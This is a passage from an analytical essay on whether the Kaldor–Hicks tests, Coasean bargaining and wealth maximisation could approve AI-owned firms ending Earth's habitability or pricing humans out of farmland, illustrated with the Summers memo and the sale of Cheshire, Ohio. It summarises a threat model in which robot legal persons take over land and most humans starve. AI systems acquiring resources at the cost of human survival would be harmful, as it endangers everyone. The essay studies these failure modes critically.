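| End habitability | Fails: firms would pay 500, and no amount is enough for humans | Passes: humans can pay only 80 of the 500 that firms want |
| Keep Earth habitable | Fails: humans can pay only 80, and firms would lose 500 | Passes: firms can offer 500, and no amount is enough for humans |

Both changes fail Kaldor's test and pass Hicks's. A government using Kaldor's test would therefore keep whichever arrangement it started with, while one using Hicks's would have grounds to switch from either arrangement to the other. Lozada (2021) proves that, in general, a change passes Hicks's test exactly when the reverse change fails Kaldor's, as in the table.

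The result of Hicks's test also depends on how much money humans have. If they had another $421 trillion, they could pay $501 trillion and still afford their necessities, and destruction would fail the test.

### What the joint name hides

Economists usually speak of a single "Kaldor-Hicks" test. Feldman's dictionary entry, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, defines it as Kaldor's test and attributes it to both men. Combining the two tests matters little when willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) are close, because the tests then nearly always agree. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, notes that the tests are more likely to conflict when the gap is large. He thinks that when some people gain and others lose, it is more useful to ask whether the gains justify the harm than to argue about which measure is technically correct.

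However, the choice of measure can decide the result. In 1993 a panel convened by the US government and chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended that surveys about environmental damage ask for WTP because it was the conservative choice, meaning that it gives a smaller figure for the damage. An analyst who followed this advice in the example would put humanity's loss at 80 and the firms' gain at 500, find a net benefit of 420, and approve the destruction as "Kaldor-Hicks efficient", even though it fails Kaldor's own test.

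A real government agency probably wouldn't make this mistake. Agencies usually put a fixed value on each life, such as the $10 million that Jones used, without asking whether anyone could pay it. Eight billion deaths would then count as a loss of $80,000 trillion, or 160 times the firms' gain. That valuation would protect people for a long time, but the total is finite, so an AI economy that kept growing could eventually gain more.

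People who aren't born yet are harder to include. In *Problems with Cost-Benefit Analysis due to WATP's inequality with WTA*, Lozada gives the example of a climate policy that would wipe out polar bears and notes that some of its opponents may not be alive yet. They can't pay anything now, so an analyst who counts only present offers would value their loss at zero.

### When compensation is possible but nobody pays it

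Destruction fails Kaldor's test in the example only because no replacement habitat exists. If one could be bought for 300, the firms could buy it for everyone and still keep 200 of their 500 gain, so destruction would pass. It would also pass Hicks's test, because humans still couldn't pay more than 80 to prevent it. But neither test requires the firms to buy the habitat. If they keep the whole 500, humans can't afford to move and they all die.

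Ian Little, an Oxford economist, objected to this feature of the tests in 1950. He doubted that many people would call a community wealthier because a change had made the rich so much richer that they could compensate the poor, if they didn't do so. Lozada applies the same objection to theft. Suppose a violinist would sell her violin for $10,000. If a thief who would have paid $12,000 steals it, the theft passes Kaldor's test. If the thief has only $500, the theft fails, even if he loves the violin more.

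Hicks was uneasy about this too. He wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers so often left compensation out. He didn't think losers should always be compensated, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a way of paying for the damage, and to subtract the cost of making the payment. If taxing the firms to pay for the habitat disrupted their business so badly that they lost more than 200, no net gain would remain and destruction would fail the test.

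HET Website describes several replies from defenders of the tests. One is to require the winners to actually compensate the losers, which turns Kaldor's test back into Pareto's. Another, from Hicks in 1941, is that if a society follows the rule consistently, people who lose from one change will gain from others, and nearly everyone will be better off in the long run. Little answered that nothing guarantees this. A landlord who loses some rent and can still buy cheaper bread can reasonably hope for it, but someone who dies in the first change can't gain from later ones.

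The most modest defence of the tests is that economists are only describing what is possible, and politicians should decide whether to make the winners compensate the losers. That seems fair as long as everybody remembers it. But if officials approve the destruction because it passed the tests and leave compensation until later, there may be nobody left to compensate.

### Scitovsky's and Boadway's paradoxes

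Tibor Scitovsky found a different problem in 1941, which is that a change and its reverse can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that Adam likes a loaf of bread as much as two bottles of wine, and Eve likes a bottle as much as two loaves. Society can have either of these arrangements:

| | Bread | Wine | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement X | 10 loaves | 6 bottles | Eve owns everything |
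| Arrangement Y | 6 loaves | 10 bottles | Adam owns everything |

In a move from X to Y, Adam could give Eve all 10 bottles and 2 loaves. She would like that as much as what she had before, and he would keep 4 loaves where he used to have nothing, so the move passes. In a move from Y to X, Eve could keep 4 bottles and give Adam all 10 loaves and 2 bottles, which he would like as much as what he had before. That move passes too, so X and Y are each better than the other.

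Scitovsky called this absurd and proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes Kaldor's test and the reverse change doesn't. In other words, the change must pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's.

Scitovsky's paradox can't arise in the habitability example. Ending habitability passes Kaldor's test only if the firms gain more than humans would accept to lose it, and saving it passes only if the firms' gain is less than humans could pay to keep it. These conditions can't both hold, because humans would demand more to lose habitability than they could pay to keep it. But the example does contain the mirror image of the paradox, since both changes pass Hicks's test and fail Kaldor's. Scitovsky's double requirement, that a change pass both tests, therefore gives no ranking.

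His repair also doesn't help when there is a replacement habitat, because destruction then meets the double requirement even if everyone dies. In 1950 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test, under which a change is an improvement only if, for every way of dividing things up beforehand, some division afterwards would be better for everyone. Destruction passes this test too, because the firms' gain exceeds the cost of the habitat by 200, which they could share out in any way. Samuelson's test removes the contradictions, but it still depends on what people could be given, whether or not they receive it.

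Robin Boadway's 1974 paradox is that adding up gains and losses in money can show a net gain even when the winner could not compensate the loser and still be better off. Suppose there are 10 loaves and 10 bottles, and all of them pass from Eve to Adam. The total stock of goods hasn't changed, so Adam has nothing extra with which to compensate Eve. At prices that match Adam's tastes, a loaf costs $2 and a bottle $1, so he has gained $30 worth of goods. At those prices Eve could buy 15 bottles for $15 and be as happy as she was before, so an analyst would subtract $15 from $30 and report a net gain of $15. But there are only 10 bottles for her to buy. If Eve then took everything back, the same calculation at prices that match her tastes would show another gain of $15.

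Feldman reports that later work found such errors to be the rule whenever relative prices change and people switch between goods. They don't arise in the basic habitability example, where prices don't change. Measured by what gainers would pay and losers would accept, both changes show a net loss. But an analyst could make the mistake Boadway described with replacement habitats by multiplying today's price for one place in a sealed city by eight billion. The total might look affordable even though there weren't enough materials or builders to provide that many places at anything like that price.

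### The Summers memo

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo suggesting that the Bank encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries, for three reasons. First, if the cost of illness and early death is measured by lost earnings, pollution costs least where wages are lowest. Second, the first units of pollution probably do less damage than later ones, so clean places can absorb more of it. Third, people care more about clean air as they get richer, partly because a slight risk of a cancer of old age matters less where many children die before they are five. The memo called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable".

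The memo leaked, and *The Economist* published part of it in February 1992. It called the language crass but the economics hard to answer. José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, wrote to Summers that his reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane". Summers said he had meant to provoke discussion and wasn't recommending dumping. Lant Pritchett, an economist who worked for him, later said he had drafted the memo and that the leaked version left out context that made its irony clear.

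Whether or not it was meant ironically, the argument resembles the one that approves the destruction of Earth. Lost earnings are neither WTP nor WTA, but like WTP they are small when the victim is poor. Suppose a factory's smoke makes people across a city too ill to work for a total of 1,000 person-years. The lost earnings are $30 million if each person earns $30,000 a year, but $500,000 if each earns $500 a year, though the illness is the same. If AI systems did all the work and people earned no wages, the cost of making people ill would be zero by this measure.

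According to the memo, most moral objections to moving the pollution could equally be used against the Bank's other proposals for freer trade. This argument has some merit, since Kaldor's original example was free trade. But Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson show in their textbook on economics and ethics that the memo rests on moral assumptions of its own, such as the idea that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. A trade might satisfy a poor country's government and still leave the people who live next to the waste worse off.

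### The offer to Guinea-Bissau

Western waste companies had already made an offer close to the memo's proposal. In 1988 they offered Guinea-Bissau, a small and very poor country in West Africa, about $600 million to take 15 million tons of toxic waste over five years. The total was roughly four times the country's annual national income, and even the yearly payment of $120 million would have equaled most of that income. The offer worked out to $40 a ton, well below the usual cost of disposing of such waste in Europe or the United States.

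This compensation was actually offered, so the usual complaint that Kaldor's test requires only hypothetical compensation doesn't apply. The country had fewer than a million people, so the offer came to more than $600 per person. The government was ready to accept but withdrew after protests at home and abroad. African governments condemned such dumping the same year, and in 1989 countries agreed on the Basel Convention, which restricts trade in hazardous waste.

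The case suggests that a rich buyer can make an offer a poor government finds very hard to refuse, even when the right clearly belongs to the poor country. It is weak evidence of what Guinea-Bissau's people would have accepted, because the money would have gone to the state while people near the dump bore the risk.

### Posner and Dworkin on wealth

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made the strongest case for treating money as the measure. He argued that judges should choose the rules that maximize society's wealth, meaning the total value of everything, measured by what people would pay for it or would accept to sell what they already own.

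Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, grounded this in consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because he agreed to the risk. Posner argued that people who benefit from efficient rules over a lifetime have likewise, in effect, agreed to the occasional loss. Drivers would accept a rule that sometimes left them without damages after an accident if it made their insurance cheap enough. His answer to the rich thief was that where people can easily bargain, we should make the thief buy the violin, because only a sale proves that he values it more.

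Posner acknowledged that his measure can give the poor little or no weight. In his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, he imagines a scarce hormone that would save a poor family's child from dwarfism or make a rich family's child a few inches taller than normal. If the rich family would pay more, the hormone is more valuable to them by his measure. In *The Economics of Justice* (1981), he added that people who can't earn enough to support themselves have no say in how society uses its resources, unless someone with money cares about them. Most of humanity could be in that position in an economy where AI systems did all the work.

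In *Is Wealth a Value?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) denies that wealth in this sense has any value of its own. He imagines a poor, sick man called Derek who would sell a favourite book for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it, though he will probably never read it. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without any payment, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin asks in what respect society is now better off, and it is hard to think of one. A voluntary sale at $2.50 would have benefited both men, but that is because each would get something he wanted more than what he gave up.

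In *Why Efficiency?* (1980), Dworkin also attacked the argument from consent. A person who would have agreed to a rule if asked still hasn't agreed to it. This objection seems right, and the consent argument is even weaker for habitability. A driver gets cheap insurance for years before any accident, but people who had received nothing from the AI economy would have had no such benefit in return for the risk.

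A court also couldn't use Posner's rule to decide who should hold the habitability right in the first place, which is a version of another of Dworkin's objections. Neither side could buy the right from the other, so a court that maximized wealth would leave it with whichever side already owned it. The court would have to assign the right before it could measure the values that are supposed to determine the assignment.

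Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defend a more limited position, that courts should pursue efficiency and the government should deal with inequality through taxes, because taxes do it with less waste. This is probably good advice for most disputes, but in the example the government would have to move over $420 trillion from the firms to humans before the firms acted. Taxing them afterwards would be too late.

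### Giving more weight to the poor

Some economists would keep the cost-benefit calculation and correct it for inequality. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends this because a dollar is worth less to people the more they have. An analyst multiplies each group's gains and losses by a weight such as

weight = (reference wealth / group's wealth per person)^η

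where η is the rate at which extra money loses its value, like γ in Jones's functions. (Governments that use weights normally base them on income. The British Treasury's guidance sets η at 1.3.) With η = 1, someone with ten times the reference wealth gets a weight of a tenth.

Suppose the 8 billion humans in the example own $12,500 each and we take that as the reference, so their loss still counts as 80. The AI firms own $1,000 trillion between them. To find their weight we have to divide this by a number of persons, and nobody knows what that number should be:

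| AI systems counted as persons | Wealth of each | Weight | Weighted gain from ending habitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1 million | 0.0125 | 6 |
| 8 billion | $125,000 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 100 billion | $10,000 | 1.25 | 625 |
| 1 trillion | $1,000 | 12.5 | 6,250 |

The weights protect humanity as long as there are fewer than 12.8 billion AI systems. Above that number, the firms' weighted gain exceeds 80, and above 80 billion the AI systems become the poor whom the weights are meant to help. A firm could change the answer by running more copies of the same program. Ordinary policy doesn't have this problem, because the number of people is clear and nobody can copy them.

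Weights also do nothing for someone who can pay nothing, because they multiply what people can pay. The neighbour who needs his whole $100,000 to live would count as zero at any weight.

*Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* presents weights as a practical way to apply a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's wellbeing into one measure. An analyst could use such a function directly and enter death as the loss of a person's whole remaining wellbeing, so that the neighbour would count. But this requires comparing different people's wellbeing, which Robbins rejected and Kaldor tried to avoid, and in this case it would also require comparing people with machines.

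### Whether gains to AI systems should count

So far the firms' 500 has counted in full. Cost-benefit analysts call the question of whose gains to include "standing", and they have argued about whether to include those of foreigners and criminals. A company's profit ordinarily counts because it belongs to people. If no human owns the firms, their profit counts only if the AI systems can be better or worse off.

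If the AIs feel nothing and have no interests, nobody gains the 500. Ending habitability would kill everyone and benefit no one, so it would fail any sensible test. On this view, Kaldor and Hicks never meant their tests for such a case, because they were comparing people's gains and losses.

If AI systems have experiences, a utilitarian who is impartial between species would count their wellbeing as fully as ours. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiaries" for AI systems that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that people with such views hold influential jobs at AI companies and might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of happy machines. It cites an estimate by Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable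 with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

AI Frontiers proposes instead that each person's concern for others should depend on how closely they are connected, a view it calls Eigenism. Humans could then care about AI systems without giving up their own survival for them. But this doesn't settle a dispute between the two, because AI systems following the same principle might care mostly about one another.

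The impartial view is also less threatening to Earth than the piece suggests. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. AI Frontiers treats this as a sign of utilitarians' priorities, but 0.01% of the Sun's output is over 200,000 times the share that falls on Earth. The danger is greater while industry is still confined to Earth, since 0.01% of the planet's resources wouldn't keep eight billion people alive.

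A utilitarian would have no reason to use the figure of 500, because it measures money rather than wellbeing. A very rich AI firm might run on software that feels nothing, or that gets no happier when the firm makes more profit. A utilitarian would need to know how much wellbeing the 500 produces, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

Someone unsure whether machines have feelings could count AI gains at a discount. If the firms gain 500 and the analyst values humanity's loss at the 80 it can pay, destruction passes once AI gains count for more than 16% of human ones. If the firms gained 50,000, 0.16% would be enough. With a gain of 500 and a replacement habitat costing 300, Kaldor's test would require 60%. But if there is no replacement and the analyst values the loss at what humans would accept for it, destruction fails even if AI gains count in full. People could then agree to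 protect habitability without first agreeing on whether machines have feelings.

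## Allow for billions of separate owners

The examples have treated humanity as a single party that could sell habitability, refuse to sell it or pool its money to buy it. All of these would be harder for eight billion separate people. According to Medema, Coase accepted in a 1959 article on radio frequencies that bargaining among many people with incomplete information could cost too much to be practical, which strengthens the case for regulation.

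### Selling one share at a time

Suppose ten farmers own equal shares of the groundwater under a valley, and a company wants to drain it. Each share drained would earn the company $4,000 but cost every farmer $1,000 in lost crops, or $10,000 in total. If the farmers sold together, they would want at least $100,000 for all the water. The company would pay at most $40,000, so the water would stay in the ground.

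Now suppose the company goes from farm to farm and offers $2,000 for each share. A farmer who sells loses only $1,000 from her own sale, because the other $9,000 of harm falls on her neighbours. She is $1,000 better off selling, whether or not they sell too. All ten farmers reason this way and accept, so each receives $2,000 but loses $10,000.

The farmers are then $80,000 worse off and the company is only $20,000 better off, so even Coase's efficiency claim fails. It fails because the farmers didn't bargain with one another. If they could bargain at no cost, they would sign a contract to sell together or not at all.

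More owners make the problem worse. If using all n shares does a total harm L, spread evenly, then each share does L/n of harm and its seller bears only L/n². Together, the n sellers would accept

n × L/n² = L/n

which is what one of them stands to lose. The ten farmers would have sold all their water for anything over $10,000.

Suppose nobody knows how many shares the firms can use before Earth becomes uninhabitable, and each share used adds the same chance of it. If 8 billion people hold one share each, a person who sells hers raises her risk of death by one in 8 billion. If her life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones, she would want an eighth of a cent for the share, provided she could spend it before the damage came. The table gives the price of all the shares, assuming each owner decides separately and governments consider only their own citizens.

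| Who owns the shares | Risk added by each share | Least the owners would accept for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One world government | 100% | No amount is enough |
| 200 governments of equal size | 0.5% | $400 trillion |
| 8 billion people | One in 8 billion | $10 million |

Firms that stood to gain $500 trillion could therefore buy the whole right from 200 governments, and any large company could buy it from 8 billion people. Dividing the right among its owners can take away nearly all the protection it would give them.

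A known threshold would prevent this. If everyone knew that Earth could survive the use of 6 billion shares but no more, and a public register counted the sales, nobody would sell another after the 6 billionth, because doing so would kill the seller too. But scientists can't predict the collapse of ecosystems that precisely.

### When everyone must agree

A rule that no sale counts unless every owner consents would protect the farmers. Each would know that refusing $2,000 would save all the water, and with it $10,000 worth of her own crops. Under the same rule for habitability, the firms couldn't make Earth uninhabitable without the consent of every person alive.

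The rule would also block deals that benefit everyone. In the example with a replacement habitat, the firms gain $500 trillion and the habitat costs $300 trillion, which leaves $200 trillion, or $25,000 per person. If one person in a thousand held out for an extra $25 million, their demands would use up the whole surplus. The deal would probably fail even if nobody held out for more money. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing to leave Earth at any price, the chance that all 8 billion would agree would be about 0.03%.

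Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved a general version of this in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. If everyone must agree and only each person knows what a decision is worth to them, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile change falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the change is worthwhile.

Property developers face this problem on a small scale. Reason's *All or Nothing at All* (1989) describes American homeowners who sold their lots to a developer as one tract and received about five times what separate sales would have brought. They first got binding commitments from reluctant neighbours, because one hold-out in an awkward spot can block such a deal. Cities sometimes force owners to sell instead, as New London, Connecticut, did for a 90-acre waterfront project covering 115 parcels. The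 Supreme Court allowed it. Robert Scharff, an economist and lawyer, notes that people usually presume hold-outs would have made a project of that size impossible without forced sales.

*Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl 2010) proposes a scheme in between, which fixes each owner's share of the proceeds in advance and taxes owners for the costs they impose on one another. It protects the owners' rights as a group, but each individual's rights only approximately. That may be acceptable for land, where an owner might get a little less than her house was worth to her. It would be a poor way to sell a habitable Earth, because anyone whose share didn't cover a replacement would die.

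### When people have to buy

Now suppose the firms hold the right and would gain only $50 trillion by using it. People could buy it for $6,250 each, and each has $10,000 to spare. Everyone would rather pay than die. But one person's $6,250 is a tiny part of the price, and if the others raise enough, she keeps Earth without paying. She therefore has a reason to leave the bill to them, which economists call free riding. If more than three in eight people kept their money, the rest couldn't raise $50 trillion even by giving all they could spare.

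An organiser could promise refunds if the total fell short. People would then risk nothing by contributing, but they would still do better if somebody else paid. Governments usually solve this with taxes, which would work here if they could all agree on who owes what.

Inequality among humans would help in this case. If ten thousand people owned $60 trillion of the $80 trillion that humanity could spare, they could save Earth on their own, and they could negotiate far more easily than eight billion people could. They would have good reason to save Earth unless they had already built a settlement for themselves.

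### What the two sides don't know about each other

Even one buyer and one seller can miss a good deal if each hides what it is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no way of bargaining can prevent this, as long as either side may walk away and no outsider adds money. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that the theorem applies only when neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile.

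A seller gains by overstating how much she values what she is selling, and a buyer gains by understating how much he values it. Rules could give both an incentive to be honest, but only by paying them more in total than the deal produces.

Myerson and Satterthwaite work through a case in which each side's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, scaled here to $0 to $100. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Suppose the seller values the thing at $30 and the buyer at $50. If each plays the best reply to the other's strategy, the seller asks for $45 and the buyer offers about $42, so they don't trade, even though any price between $30 and $50 would have benefited both.

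No other rules would do better on average. Under the best rules, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. As a result, 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but the parties lose only 16% of the possible gain because the failed deals are the least valuable ones. But a single failed deal over habitability could mean extinction.

People bargaining for their lives might bluff less, though. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that neither side minds risk and that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much it has. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough. Both are very large for someone who will die without a deal. She would probably offer close to everything she could spare, which makes a deal more likely but on terrible terms for her.

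*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2002) is the source of the bias mentioned earlier towards whoever already holds the right. When two sides bargain over something they can divide, such as the amount of heat that AI firms release, they trade too little and stay too close to where they started. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Private Information* (McKelvey and Page, 2001) tested this with pairs of people. Pairs with private information reached less efficient outcomes than pairs who knew each other's values. They also showed more bias towards the starting point, and many failed to agree.

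Their theory assumes no wealth effects. So the first assignment of the right would matter even if humans and AI firms were equally rich.

### The company that bought a village

In 2002, American Electric Power agreed to buy nearly all of Cheshire, Ohio, a village of 221 people next to its coal-fired General James M. Gavin power station. The plant had opened in 1974, and villagers had welcomed the jobs. Leon (2021), in *The strange deal that created a ghost town*, traces the trouble to equipment meant to clean the plant's exhaust. One new system cut nitrogen oxides but produced a little more sulphur trioxide, which mixed with water vapour from another system to form a mist of sulphuric acid.

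Blue clouds of this mist came down on the village more than a dozen times in the summer of 2001. People reported burning eyes, headaches and sores on their lips. They hired lawyers to look into suing, and the lawyers suggested that the company buy the village instead.

The power company paid $20 million for 90 homes and about 200 parcels of land. The Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind* puts the offers at two to three times the homes' assessed values, while The Independent's *Power firm buys town for $20m* reports roughly three times their market value. Those values were low because few people wanted to live beside the plant. Homeowners received about $150,000 each, by Leon's account, and the lawyers took $5.6 million. Sidoti's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue* reports that renters were to get $5,000 for every year they had lived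 there. In return, residents gave up the right to sue over any later illness. Some elderly sellers could stay in their homes rent-free until they died.

A $7 million repair seems to have stopped the clouds, so the company didn't have to buy the village to end the harm. It also wanted riverfront land for unloading coal, a buffer around the plant and an end to the threat of lawsuits. Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2004) interviewed people in the village for *Selling Mayberry* and concluded that the sale was not a simple Coasean bargain, even though the plant was worth far more than the village.

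About a dozen people refused to sell. Beulah "Boots" Hern, 82, turned down $242,000 and asked for $1.5 million, then lowered her price to $1 million, although she had already picked out a house downriver. Gladys Rife, 80, had kept house in Cheshire since 1940 and said she would stay even if the shops and the church closed. A higher offer might have persuaded Hern to sell, but probably not Rife.

Under standard theory, hold-outs like these should have wrecked the deal. Siegelman and Parchomovsky argue that they didn't because the residents were a community, so what each one did affected what the others' homes were worth to them. The newspaper interviews fit this explanation. A former mayor said he would have been happy to stay, but feared that an unsold house would soon be worthless. Each neighbour who signed made staying less attractive, so refusing to sell was a weak way to push up the price.

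The terms also helped, because the company could withdraw if it didn't get the plots it needed most but could build around the others. So Hern and Rife could keep their homes without being able to stop the sale.

The deal also left out homeowners just beyond the village boundary, who breathed the same air. Some put up signs reading "Left Behind". In 2004, a campaign to bring 170 of these neighbours into the village failed because the county found that too few property owners had signed, according to the Associated Press' *Attempt to revive ghost town fails*. The campaigners had counted 85 owners in the area, but the county counted 121. A register of everyone with a claim to the atmosphere would be hard to draw up if people can't agree on who owns two square miles of Ohio.

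### Why Earth would be harder to sell

The people of Cheshire could move nearby. One family chose a house about 15 miles away, and $150,000 was enough to buy a home in the area. In the terms of the earlier examples, the residents had a cheap replacement habitat, and the buyer paid for it. That probably contributed more to the deal's success than how they bargained.

Those who refused could also stay in the village and survive, though with fewer neighbours and services. But if most people sold the right to a habitable Earth, the rest would lose breathable air. They would need a veto to protect themselves, and giving them one would almost certainly block the sale.

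The villagers could also threaten to sue, and the company took the threat seriously enough to pay them for a promise not to. But they doubted they could beat a company with $61 billion in yearly revenue, and one 87-year-old later wondered whether the village had sold too cheaply. People facing a much richer AI economy might take the first offer because they, too, doubt they could win in court.

### AI agents as negotiators

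Krier thinks personal AI agents could make bargaining in large groups much easier. If a factory wanted to emit more smoke, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for all of them. The ten farmers needed a coalition like this. It would work as long as members couldn't leave and sell alone, which each would be tempted to do.

Better information wouldn't remove the temptation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all of its savings on wages, but the workers' lost spending hurts every firm in the market. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss it causes. They all automate more than is good for their own profits, even though they can all see what will happen, and no voluntary agreement among them is self-enforcing. The farmers were in the same position. Agents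 would have to sign enforceable contracts, and Krier suggests that automated escrow accounts, which hold money until both sides have done their part, could provide some of the enforcement.

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with hold-outs. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Krier argues that members wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same amount and a padded number can only lose the deal. This is true for most members, but if everyone must agree, the price has to satisfy the most reluctant member, so that member's number sets it. If one person in 8 billion wanted $1 million, the firms would have to pay everyone $1 million, or $8,000 trillion in all. Mailath and Postlewaite's result holds even if negotiating takes no time or effort, so it applies to faster negotiators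 too.

To discourage absurd prices, Krier would charge members a regular tax on whatever price they claim. This might work well for a new building in a neighbourhood, but for habitability it would punish people who told the truth. At a 1% rate, a person who valued her life at $10 million would owe $100,000 a year, which is eight times the average person's total wealth in the example. She would have to claim a price low enough to afford the tax. Her willingness to accept would then depend on her wealth, just as her willingness to pay does, and she would lose most of the benefit of holding the right.

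Krier also suggests that a coalition that vetoes a project should compensate the others for their losses. People who refused to sell Earth would then owe the firms $500 trillion, the same sum they would have to pay if the firms held the right. Krier doesn't propose either rule for this purpose and would leave catastrophic risks to the state. But a government that adopted the rules for ordinary disputes would have to exclude habitability from them.

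Agents could help more when people have to buy. In that case, the firms mainly don't know how much people can afford, and an agent could prove what its owner has without revealing much else. With that proof, the firms wouldn't ask for more than people could pay, but they would also know that they could ask for everything people could spare.

### Selling on behalf of others

Close to a third of the people alive are children. In Cheshire, parents decided for their children, and some sold partly to get them away from the plant. Ron and Lori Hammond's younger daughter had needed hospital treatment during the summer of the blue clouds. But ABC News' *Unique Solution to Industrial Pollution* (2002) reports that when the deal was announced, buses were still due to take local children to schools a few hundred yards from the plant.

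Parents can usually make such decisions because they have to act in the child's interest, and moving away from the plant was plausibly in the Hammond girls' interest. No parent could justify selling a child's share of a habitable Earth for cash on those grounds. Trading it for a place in a good replacement habitat might be justified if the child could count on that place for life.

A vote is the usual way to deal with adults who object. But it lets 51% of people sell what the other 49% need to live, and the losers couldn't escape the result by keeping their own shares, the way Rife kept her house. Paying the losers the same as everyone else wouldn't settle the matter. Many Nauruans refused Curtis Island for reasons unrelated to its value, and a majority that accepted a replacement habitat would have to move people like them by force or leave them to die.

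People not yet born can't vote, sell or be paid. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, as many people will be born in the next 62 years as are alive today. In Nauru, the people who sold the phosphate spent most of the money, and their descendants inherited the mined land. If one generation sold the Earth's habitability, to be given up a century later, it could likewise spend the money and leave its descendants an uninhabitable planet.

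It is also unclear whether such a sale would wrong people born later. If everyone moved to a replacement habitat, different couples would meet and different children would be born. A person born there couldn't complain that he would have been better off on Earth, because without the move he would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If Earth became uninhabitable and nobody moved, there would be no later people to complain, but few people would think that made the sale better.

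A government could appoint a trustee to hold shares for future people. The trustee could reasonably sell only in exchange for a replacement that was at least as good as Earth and able to support every later generation. The trustee would have to refuse every offer until somebody had built such a replacement and shown that it lasted, so the arrangement would work much like a ban on selling.

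## Check whether humans could lose food and land through ordinary prices

A ban on selling the habitability right wouldn't stop people from selling farmland. Even if AI firms left the air clean and the temperature steady, and bought land, water and energy from willing sellers, their bids could push prices so high that people without assets couldn't afford food.

### A harm that works through prices

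Suppose a woman grows her food on a field she rents from a neighbour for $300 a year, and an AI firm offers the neighbour $1,000 a year. If she matches the offer, she is $700 a year worse off and the neighbour is $700 a year better off. Economists call her loss a pecuniary externality, a harm that one person's buying or selling does to others by changing prices. Smoke that killed her crop would be an ordinary externality, because it would destroy food and nobody would receive what she lost.

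Standard theory doesn't count a pecuniary externality as an inefficiency, because sellers gain whatever buyers lose from a higher price. If the woman can pay at most $500, the neighbour rents the field to the firm and she goes without. That outcome is Pareto-efficient, because renting her the field for $500 would leave the neighbour $500 worse off.

Coasean bargaining can't help her either, because it works by finding deals that people have missed, and there are none here. The neighbour clearly owns the field, and she could keep it only by offering money she doesn't have. Cheaper negotiation would just help the firm find the field sooner. As with Block's farmer and her garden, her offer depends on how much money she has, not on how much she would lose.

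Economists make an exception when people can't insure against a change in prices. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that this exception applies to AI's effect on wages. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or owners of capital, the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody sells such insurance, but taxes could make the same transfers. This is a good argument for redistribution, but private bargaining wouldn't produce it, because the winners have no reason to pay once they know they have won.

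### Farmland under solar panels

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how competition for land could kill nearly everyone. In their scenario, some countries give robots legal rights, and in 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main consumers too. In one region after another, land becomes more profitable for solar panels and other equipment for machines than for crops. Food runs short, and people have neither the money nor the votes to protect farming. Most people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

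The outcome depends heavily on who owns the farmland, which the scenario doesn't specify. Human owners who leased their fields for solar panels would collect rent and could spend it on food. A shortage would also raise the price of food until some land went back to farming, unless hungry people had almost nothing to spend. So whether people starve depends on how much money they have and how much the machines bid for land.

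### The price at which farming wins the land back

Illinois has some of the best farmland in the United States, and solar companies already compete for it. Worrell, Tsay and Schnitkey (2026), in *Rents and Prices Outlook*, report that the best land there rents for $384 an acre and that farm managers expect corn to sell for $4.54 a bushel. Purdue University (2026) puts the yield of the best land in neighbouring Indiana at 237 bushels an acre. At that yield and price, the corn from an acre would sell for $1,076.

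Most new solar and wind leases in Illinois pay between $1,000 and $1,999 an acre, according to AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026). A lease at $1,500 an acre pays the landowner more than the corn crop on that acre is worth, even before subtracting the cost of growing it.

If a farmer's other costs stay the same, she can match a rival's rent of S dollars an acre only when the price of a bushel reaches

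p = 4.54 + (S − 384)/237

For the $1,500 lease, that is $9.25, or about twice the present price.

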